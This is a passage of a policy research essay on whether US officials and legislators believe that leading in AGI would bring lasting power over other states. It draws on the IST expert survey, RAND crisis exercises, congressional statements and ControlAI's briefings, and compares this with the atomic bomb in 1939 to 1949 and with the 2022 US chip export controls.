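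IST then asked how high a risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Someone who would accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe must either value leadership very highly or think the risk will exist no matter who leads.

The headline of the launch, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), was that a majority of national security experts considered the risk of catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate. Only 56 respondents, however, gave concrete answers to both of the questions behind this comparison. IST's percentages imply these numbers:

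| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Respondents | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | – | 50% |

The headline's majority consists of 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could be slightly above or below their limits.

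### What they said about power between states

None of the survey's 58 findings concerns whether the first state to build AGI would gain lasting power over others, though some answers are closely related. When respondents ranked their concerns about military AI, an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third, behind decisions that move too fast for human commanders and weapons that kill without human authorisation. Among threats to national security in general, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three.

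These answers are compatible with the dominance argument, but respondents could give them without believing it. An officer who fears that China will have better drones in 2028 would choose the same option as one who fears that China will rule the world in 2040. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also quote a respondent who thought the decisive competition might be over which country's models other governments and their armed forces come to depend on. That claim concerns lasting influence, but it doesn't depend on who reaches AGI first.

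Among respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% expected it to reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. Most of the rest said it would depend on factors such as how the two countries use AI and which is ahead. Preventive-war theory gives one reason to fear escalation, but false alarms and hasty decisions could also cause it, and IST did not ask respondents which mechanism they had in mind.

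The respondents disagreed about how fast to develop AI. When IST asked them to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this slightly skewed toward caution, but the difference between the last two groups is about three people. The respondents agreed more about what to build. Only 10% would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although this is the kind of system the dominance argument is about.

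About 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed the idea. Yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, and testing models as the most effective. These views are compatible, since a person may think a treaty is worth trying without expecting much from it. Some respondents supported a treaty only if governments could enforce it.

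### Recruitment and sponsorship

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who rarely think about AI were unlikely to receive an invitation and had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in their appendix on limitations that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and share IST's interest in risk and governance.

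If all 111 participants answered the question about timing, about 89 of them expected AGI by 2035. Had all 350 people answered, the share expecting AGI by then could have been anywhere from 25%, if none of the others agreed, to 94%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. The range also covers only people in or near IST's networks, so the survey can't be used to estimate what the rest of the national security workforce thinks.

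Because of how they were recruited, the respondents are probably more familiar with AGI than their colleagues, and perhaps more inclined to expect it soon. It is harder to predict whether they are more concerned about it, because people enthusiastic about AI also work on AI policy.

There is no sign that FLI influenced anyone's answers, and IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Sponsorship can still affect which questions researchers ask. According to the foreword, the project's original aim was to learn how officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits. A sponsor more interested in military advantage might have asked how long an early lead would last.

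The format may have had smaller effects on the answers. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which tends to favour those near the top, and sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt pressure to sound responsible. All the respondents were based in the United States.

### The claimed gap between judgment and action

In the survey's foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan describe a "gap between judgment and action" as the finding that underlies all the others. They argue that the national security community has judged AI largely correctly, but that its institutions have not acted on that judgment.

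The survey supports a weaker claim, because IST measured judgments and did not track what any agency did. Its only evidence about action is respondents' opinions. Of the respondents, 59% named slow response as a significant gap in America's defences against AI threats, and several wrote that the government has no framework for acting on a warning that people are losing control of AI. These opinions deserve weight because many respondents have seen the agencies from the inside. But respondents were divided almost evenly between speed and safety, so they had no shared view for institutions to act on. Some institutions have also acted. Congress, for example, created an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon.

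Inaction also would not show that officials doubt their own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may choose differently because they have different goals, budgets and tolerance for risk. They add that decision-makers have often made little use of forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event which policy would change the odds. An official who expects AGI in 2032 might reasonably do nothing unusual if no available measure seems likely to help. To establish a gap between belief and action, researchers would have to follow the same officials from a forecast to a budget request, a memo or a vote.

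### RAND's Two Moonshots exercises

RAND's crisis exercises are closer to a real decision, because participants have to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one fictional crisis. Participants discussed options prepared by their staffs and advised the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

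*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format RAND uses throughout the series. RAND chooses 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge, and they meet for two hours without preparation to face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by the time the Two Moonshots report came out, according to Rich Girven, who writes about the series for RAND.

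The crisis in Two Moonshots had two turns:

1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

Participants first had to decide how much to believe these claims. China had based its deadline on the assumption that AGI was a year away, and the American company stood to gain from calling its product AGI. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and also discussed giving them access to sensitive or classified data.

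They then debated what would happen if China reached AGI first, and disagreed about whether the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Views on this question also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

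A simple calculation shows why this one belief can matter so much. Suppose that falling behind China permanently would mean a loss of 100, and falling behind temporarily a loss of 10. A confrontational measure lowers the chance of falling behind by 20 percentage points, but the added danger of a crisis amounts to a loss of 8. If p is the probability that the first mover's advantage would last, the benefit of the measure is:

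0.2 × (100p + 10(1 − p)) = 2 + 18p

The benefit exceeds 8 once p is above one third. Someone who puts p at 0.2 expects a benefit of 5.6 and rejects the measure, while someone who agrees on everything else but puts p at 0.6 expects 12.8 and accepts it. Both would support a measure that had the same effect at a loss of only 1. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the exercises, where people often recommended investment and energy reform but disagreed about the riskier options depending on how long they thought a lead would last.

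The exercises are thus better evidence than the IST survey that some people in policy circles have heard the dominance argument and use it in their reasoning, but they do not show that the belief causes their choices. RAND did not assign beliefs at random, so a participant who already favoured confronting China may have adopted the first-mover argument to justify it. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that an early lead would last and others that it would fade. The scenario also introduced the idea of a race to every participant from the first turn, and nobody had to defend a recommendation to Congress or face its consequences.

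Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. If Two Moonshots had a similar mix, its findings reflect the views of Washington's policy community more than those of the U.S. government.

Other RAND researchers treat the same belief as central. One RAND report models the race to AGI as a choice based on the perceived benefit of moving first and the perceived risk of going fast. Because the model assumes the pattern seen in the exercises, it cannot confirm that pattern. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an enduring advantage would endanger the United States. They recommend a strategy that draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and includes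 more resilient AI infrastructure, so that fewer states see a reason to start a conflict.

### What legislators say in public

Most of the evidence about members of Congress comes from their public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong essay from January 2026, used one AI model to collect statements by every member and another to score them. Only about 20 of the 535 members, from both parties, appeared to take AGI seriously, and the model found no substantial statement on AI from 151. Most members who spoke about AI linked it to competition with China, and the most conservative were more likely to give competition as their only concern.

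The essay lists 21 members of Congress and describes seven of them as mainly or exclusively worried about losing a race with China. Representative Brett Guthrie said that winning in AI was as important as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, which is close to a claim about lasting power. Senator Pete Ricketts suggested that the finish line might be AGI. Representative Eric Burlison is on the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view that many people who doubt that AGI is near would share.

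The author acknowledges that the scores are noisy. A member may talk about a race because voters dislike China, or keep quiet about AGI because it sounds like science fiction. The low count is still informative, because members who want to justify spending or controls by appealing to lasting dominance have good reason to make that argument in public.

In meetings and hearings, lawmakers have raised many different concerns:

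- At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out until people know it is safe, as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports.
- At a House roundtable in April 2026, members' worries included federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography, military AI that refuses to use lethal force, and energy use, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*.
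- The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu together with security experts. They broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten national security and global stability, but not on what AGI means.

Foster and Lieu are already among the 21 members in the LessWrong essay, so their attending an event about AGI is little further evidence of what their colleagues believe.

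Larger surveys in Washington have covered how officials use AI and how they would regulate it, but not whether they expect it to change the balance of power. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of the 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed by Penta Group, a consultancy, said AI informs their perspective on issues, up from 17% in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a poll in which 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules.

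### Briefing campaigns

Legislators also hear about advanced AI from people who want something from them, and from one another. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models that can find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan session on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

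The best-documented campaign is in Britain, where ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, gave introductory briefings to 140 parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI asked them to endorse a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction, describes superintelligence as a danger to national security and calls for binding regulation. More than 100 parliamentarians signed it, although staffers had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

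García Martínez found that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, who found it easier to join once people they trusted had joined. Emails from constituents helped, as did visible harms such as sexual deepfakes. A lawmaker's party mattered less than personal background, such as experience in computing. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do, and García Martínez has since raised practical steps earlier in briefings. Similarly, the mayors in the Brazilian experiment heard about a simple, cheap measure from an organisation they trusted.

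The 100 signatures and 140 briefings do not show that most lawmakers who hear the argument accept it. The signatories and the people briefed may not be the same, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to persuasion than those who did not. The account also comes from the person who ran the briefings.

The campaign shows that politicians will publicly endorse a long-run argument about AI. But the campaign argued that superintelligence could escape everyone's control, which gives Britain no reason to build it first. A parliamentarian could sign without having an opinion on whether an AI lead brings power over other states.

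ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the group's work with prompting hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. In the United States, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban. Canadian officials have also examined AI and national security on their own initiative. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise in spring 2025 that the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted with a Canadian think tank.

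Legislation is a better test of how much the belief matters than a signature, which takes a lawmaker little effort and binds nobody. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 11 British MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment to create legal powers for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. At least two of them had signed ControlAI's statement. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

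## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Between 1939 and 1949, scientists twice urged the US government to act on consequences that nobody had yet observed. They first wanted it to develop a weapon that might prove impossible to build. Later, some of them wanted it to place that weapon under international control before other countries built their own. The government spent almost $2 billion building the bomb. It also presented a plan for international control to the United Nations but kept making bombs in the meantime, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

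### From a letter to a programme

In late 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Each split releases energy and usually two more neutrons, which can split further atoms, so an unchecked chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939, he helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that urged the government to support uranium research.

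According to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt's friend Alexander Sachs brought him the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt worried about finding the money and promised nothing, but he agreed over breakfast the next morning that the subject was worth exploring. He thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs. Even so, he began by setting up a committee. By November, it had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020).

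At that point nobody could tell Roosevelt whether a bomb would work. By March 1940 physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). This was promising for power stations, but a bomb needed fast neutrons, because a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before it released much energy. To test fast neutrons, physicists needed concentrated uranium-235, which they did not have.

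Two refugee physicists in Britain made progress by calculation. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put the critical size, above which uranium-235 explodes, at about one pound. They could not give a reliable cost but thought it "certainly not prohibitive". The British government then set up a group, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In its report of July 1941, the MAUD Committee (1941) described a specific bomb:

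- It would contain about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT.
- A plant would separate the uranium-235 by forcing a uranium gas through very fine gauze.
- The plant would cost about £5 million and produce enough for three bombs a month.
- The material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. It also made a brief long-run argument that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

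Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime science office, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and at what cost, but not to start production without permission.

In November, an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. At the output the British had planned, about a kilogram a day, making enough for one bomb would take two days at the low end of Compton's range and more than three months at the high end. The uncertainty therefore affected how many bombs the country could have more than whether it could have any. Roosevelt approved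 the report in January 1942 and authorised the full effort, the Manhattan Project, that December. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the project's total cost at about $1.9 billion, 19 times Compton's upper figure, which covered only separation.

### What changed between 1939 and 1942

Fear of a German bomb cannot explain the change by itself, because Roosevelt already had that fear in 1939, though it later grew stronger. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* notes that since spring 1940 Germany had devoted a large part of a leading Berlin research institute to uranium. The fear was largely mistaken. Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* recounts that Einstein later said he would not have lifted a finger if he had known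 this.

The MAUD report had better physics and also came from more persuasive people, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The MAUD committee's members had high credibility with Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt. But Einstein was also a famous scientist, and his letter had led only to a committee. Days before the MAUD draft arrived, Bush had read a report on uranium from the US National Academy of Sciences and found it disappointing. Both cases suggest that the design, cost and date in the MAUD report mattered more than its authors' prestige.

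The war mattered mainly because it brought funding. Roosevelt approved the research before America joined the war, but most of the spending came afterwards. Secrecy also removed many of the usual obstacles to long-term investment, including objections from voters, who did not know the project existed. In March 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) listed the only people then considering general policy: the vice president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff, Conant and Bush himself.

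Roosevelt clearly heard the case for building the bomb, and the scale of his spending suggests that he believed it. But that case was mostly about the war he was fighting. He would probably have built the bomb without any argument about power after the war, because the chance that Hitler would have one within a few years was reason enough. The modest spending of 1939 to 1941 suggests that the programme would have been much smaller without the war. Work on the bomb also continued after its original purpose was gone. Allied investigators had dispelled the fear of a German bomb in 1944, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans still tested their first bomb that July, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

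### Warnings about the post-war order

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the long-run argument to Winston Churchill and then to Roosevelt. He told them that an arms race would follow the war unless they informed the Soviet Union about the bomb and began negotiating international control. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but in September the two leaders rejected the idea in a secret note. Churchill later enclosed a copy of the note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Bush complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through".

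General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued instead that if America kept its lead, it would be much safer and world peace would be more likely (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, disputed this in June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, considered three ways to stay safe without an agreement:

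1. America could keep its methods secret, but foreign physicists already knew the basic science.
2. It could buy up the world's uranium, but a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own.
3. It could build more and better bombs, but a rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first.

The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons. It also argued that if control was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, America should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its head start.

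The report was addressed to the War Department's committee on atomic policy. The committee's scientific panel, which included Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, disagreed with the report. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel concluded that no technical demonstration would convince Japan to surrender. Project authorities inked out some sentences in every copy of the report.

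Secretary of War Henry Stimson came to share part of the scientists' view. In a paper he gave President Harry Truman in July 1945, Stimson hoped to use America's head start to win political freedoms inside Russia. By September he had decided this would not work. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) recommended approaching Moscow directly. America would offer to stop making bombs and lock away those it had if Russia and Britain accepted the same restrictions. He thought that whether Russia was a cooperative partner by the time it had a bomb mattered far more than whether it took four years or twenty to build one.

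Stimson presented the plan to the Cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. According to the Department of Energy, the discussion turned into an argument about sharing secrets, which about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen polled opposed. Patterson endorsed Stimson's plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Truman never fully committed to it and turned instead to a plan by Bush for negotiations through the United Nations.

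### The plan for international control

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. A board led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, drafted the committee's proposals. The result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that no state would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could run their own power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which Oppenheimer mistakenly hoped would be hard to turn into weapons.

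Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the American plan. Baruch made it tougher by adding guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. On 14 June, he told the UN that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and consider how to check compliance only after the ban took effect. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

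The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months in which neither side changed its position. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each probably enough to prevent an agreement. They rely most on the historian Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

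One difference between Baruch's plan and Gromyko's was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium early, while America could keep making bombs and would hand them over only at the end. If America withdrew halfway, it would have learned a lot about Soviet uranium while giving up little. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have taken the risk, because it would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

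Inspection raised a similar problem, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have found targets for an American attack. Joseph Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in any case, and from August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

American officials also thought they could afford to fail, because many expected their monopoly to last.

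| Source of estimate | Date | Time other countries would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the head start, eight to ten to draw even |
| Stimson | September 1945 | Four to twenty years |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years |
| Actual Soviet test | August 1949 | Four years after Hiroshima |

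The worst of these forecasts, Groves's, had the most influence. Truman believed in a long monopoly because Groves seemed to know more than anyone else. Groves was counting on an Allied effort to buy up uranium, which he said controlled 97% of world output. Because he kept the effort secret, few people could question his reasoning. Security rules also stopped Bush, Conant and Szilard from arguing their case widely.

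Many officials also assumed that the war-damaged Soviet economy could not support such a project. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A project of that size would have taken less than 2% of each year's output if spread over four years. Spies and an official American history of the bomb, whose publication Groves had supported, also helped the Soviet Union.

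Two presidents, a prime minister and the Cabinet heard the long-run argument for control. Stimson seems to have believed it, although he was retiring and had little to lose by saying so. Truman was interested for some months, and historians doubt that Baruch was ever strongly committed. The US government as a whole never showed that it believed the argument by giving up making bombs.

Truman would probably have proposed something anyway, because the public wanted action and Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department. Without the scientists, though, an official American plan probably would not have included a world authority that owned uranium mines. The policy lasted about a year, and by early 1947 only token debate remained.

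### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

Some people did expect the bomb to bring lasting power. Churchill thought it could keep the Soviet Union in check and secure American and British domination of world affairs for some time. Byrnes hoped, more modestly, that it would make the Soviets more agreeable at a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved little.

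Others, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to use or threaten force before the monopoly ended. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for America to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

The United States was in a poor position to carry out such a threat. In January 1946, military planners assumed they would need 196 bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the country had about seven, and a year later it had 13. Secrecy was so strict that the planners did not know how many bombs existed, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the number in 1947. The Americans also had little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. A strike would probably have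 led the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe, and the American public was tired of war. In the simplified model of preventive war set out earlier, a state never attacks if its current chance of winning is even or worse, however far it expects that chance to fall.

Groves's forecast also weakened the case for attacking the Soviet Union. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years saw no urgent reason either to fight to keep it or to give it up. Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

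This history is evidence against the idea that a lead in a powerful technology turns into dominance without further effort. It is weaker evidence about what a government could do with a larger lead and the will to use it, because the United States had few bombs and chose not to fight.

### Limits of the comparison

The bomb was a state project from the start, which let Roosevelt fund it, hide it and decide who worked on policy. Private companies lead the development of AI and sell it around the world, so a government that wants to direct it has to buy, regulate or take over work already under way.

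An atomic bomb requires scarce ore and enormous factories, yet the attempt to monopolise uranium failed within four years. Trained models and research ideas are easier to copy than a bomb factory, although governments can restrict advanced chips much as they tried to restrict uranium.

Success was also easy to recognise. The test in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked, and the bombing of Hiroshima showed the world what it could do. A "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which some people called for in 2024, would have no equally clear sign of success.

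Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which makes America's failure to dominate after 1945 less reassuring. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could reduce America's advantage without matching its whole arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of better AI levels off.

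## The American chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks later, so the rule predated most politicians' interest in language models. Several of the officials behind the rule had been arguing since at least 2020 that AI would become central to national power and that computing power would determine who led in it.

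The rule is therefore a clear case of a government acting on a forecast about AI. It is harder to show that the forecast included one state gaining lasting power over others, or that the government would have done less without the forecast.

### How scaling laws made chips a point of leverage

Language models learn by predicting text. In 2020, Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic published a paper showing that a model's error at this task falls smoothly as developers use more compute to train it. Researchers call a regularity of this kind a scaling law. A simplified version is:

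error = a × C^(−0.05)

Here C is training compute and a is a constant. With this illustrative exponent, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. The returns diminish predictably, so a company can expect a larger model to be better before paying for it.

In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, Buchanan says scaling laws convinced him that AI would matter for international affairs and that computing power was the key to it. He came to this view as a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, before he became a White House adviser on AI. In the summer of 2020, he argued in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the United States should worry less about data and more about compute. The essay is better evidence of what he believed than any later interview, because he wrote it before he could know whether he was right.

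Compute also appealed to officials because it is easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Advanced chips are physical goods that depend on a few suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. During Donald Trump's first term, the US government had already pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chip-making machines out of China. In 2019 it also forbade American sales to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, but suppliers replied that their products were not shipped from the United States. So in 2020 the government turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made anywhere with American inputs or know-how.

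The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, interviewed former officials for a history of President Joe Biden's China strategy. It reports that the White House technology staff assumed an exponential relationship between compute and AI capabilities over time, and therefore that small early measures would have large effects later. A scaling law alone doesn't imply this, because returns to compute diminish, so the large later effects would have to come from growth in compute.

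Suppose two countries each start with one unit of compute, and the leader's compute quadruples every year. Export controls could cut the follower's compute once by three quarters and then let it grow as fast as the leader's, or they could limit its growth to a doubling every year.

| Year | Leader | Follower after a one-time loss | Follower with slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
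| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 32 |

A follower that suffers only the one-time loss stays exactly a year behind, while one that also grows more slowly has 1/32 of the leader's compute by the fifth year. Acting early therefore produces a widening gap only if the controls keep slowing the follower down.

Even then, the follower's error would be only about 19% higher than the leader's under the formula above. Scaling laws gave officials a good reason to expect better models from more compute, but officials needed other grounds for believing that better models would bring power over other states.

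### The group and its access to Jake Sullivan

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names five people who took the idea into government in 2021:

- **Jason Matheny** had led CSET. He took a post that spanned the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office.
- **Tarun Chhabra**, also from CSET, ran technology policy at the NSC. Several former officials call him a key architect of the controls.
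- **Ben Buchanan** and **Saif Khan** had worked with Chhabra on CSET reports that urged America and its allies to control the flow of chips and chip-making machines to China.
- **Chris McGuire** had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created. It recommended export controls in a 750-page report in 2021.

During the presidential transition, the incoming Biden administration told the group to start work on controls for chip-making machines. Senior people in Biden's team were therefore interested in restricting China's chip industry before the group held any official position. The group's plan went further, by also covering AI chips and using the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling them to China.

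Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed the work. He had set up an NSC directorate for technology, and Buchanan recalls that he gave the group "a lot of rope" while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most people's attention. Sullivan says in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that staff without responsibility for the daily crises would bang on his door to remind him about long-term issues such as chip controls. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that demonstrations of AI systems early in his time in office had made an impression on him.

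Like the people who briefed the Brazilian mayors, Sullivan's advisers had their listener's trust and a specific policy to propose. They also had data on how AI performance depends on compute, although nobody had measured what a lead in AI would do for a country.

### A dispute about whether China would catch up

A committee of the administration's most senior national security officials approved the technology staff's strategy paper in the summer of 2021. A first plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year, but the rule did not come out until October 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted strict controls, while the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury were more doubtful.

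The Treasury was the most vocal critic in this first round, though accounts of the dispute often set the White House against Commerce. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever America did. They thought that cutting off chips would push China to build its own industry, and that Washington would have more leverage in later negotiations if Chinese AI ran on American hardware. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the same view.

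The Treasury's argument is a version of the objection that followers can catch up easily. The NSC staff replied that China was trying to replace American technology anyway, and that it lacked the expertise to build the most advanced machines. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, accepts part of the Treasury's case. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says that there is almost no chance of stopping China from developing its own chips, and that what matters is what happens in the meantime. If he is right, the value of the controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives, because a few years of Chinese weakness in chips would matter far more if AI transformed armies and economies during those years.

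Biden sided with the NSC. Carnegie's interviewees say he did so because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives, a much simpler reason than a forecast about AI.

Commerce remained sceptical while it carried out the policy. In 2023 it proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equivalent to one that officials were about to ban, and the White House and three other agencies overruled it. Yet Raimondo also pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to tighten their own controls. In December 2024 she said that trying to hold China back was a fool's errand.

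### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

Sullivan announced the new approach in a speech on 16 September 2022. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. Because advanced chips were so fundamental, he said, America now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

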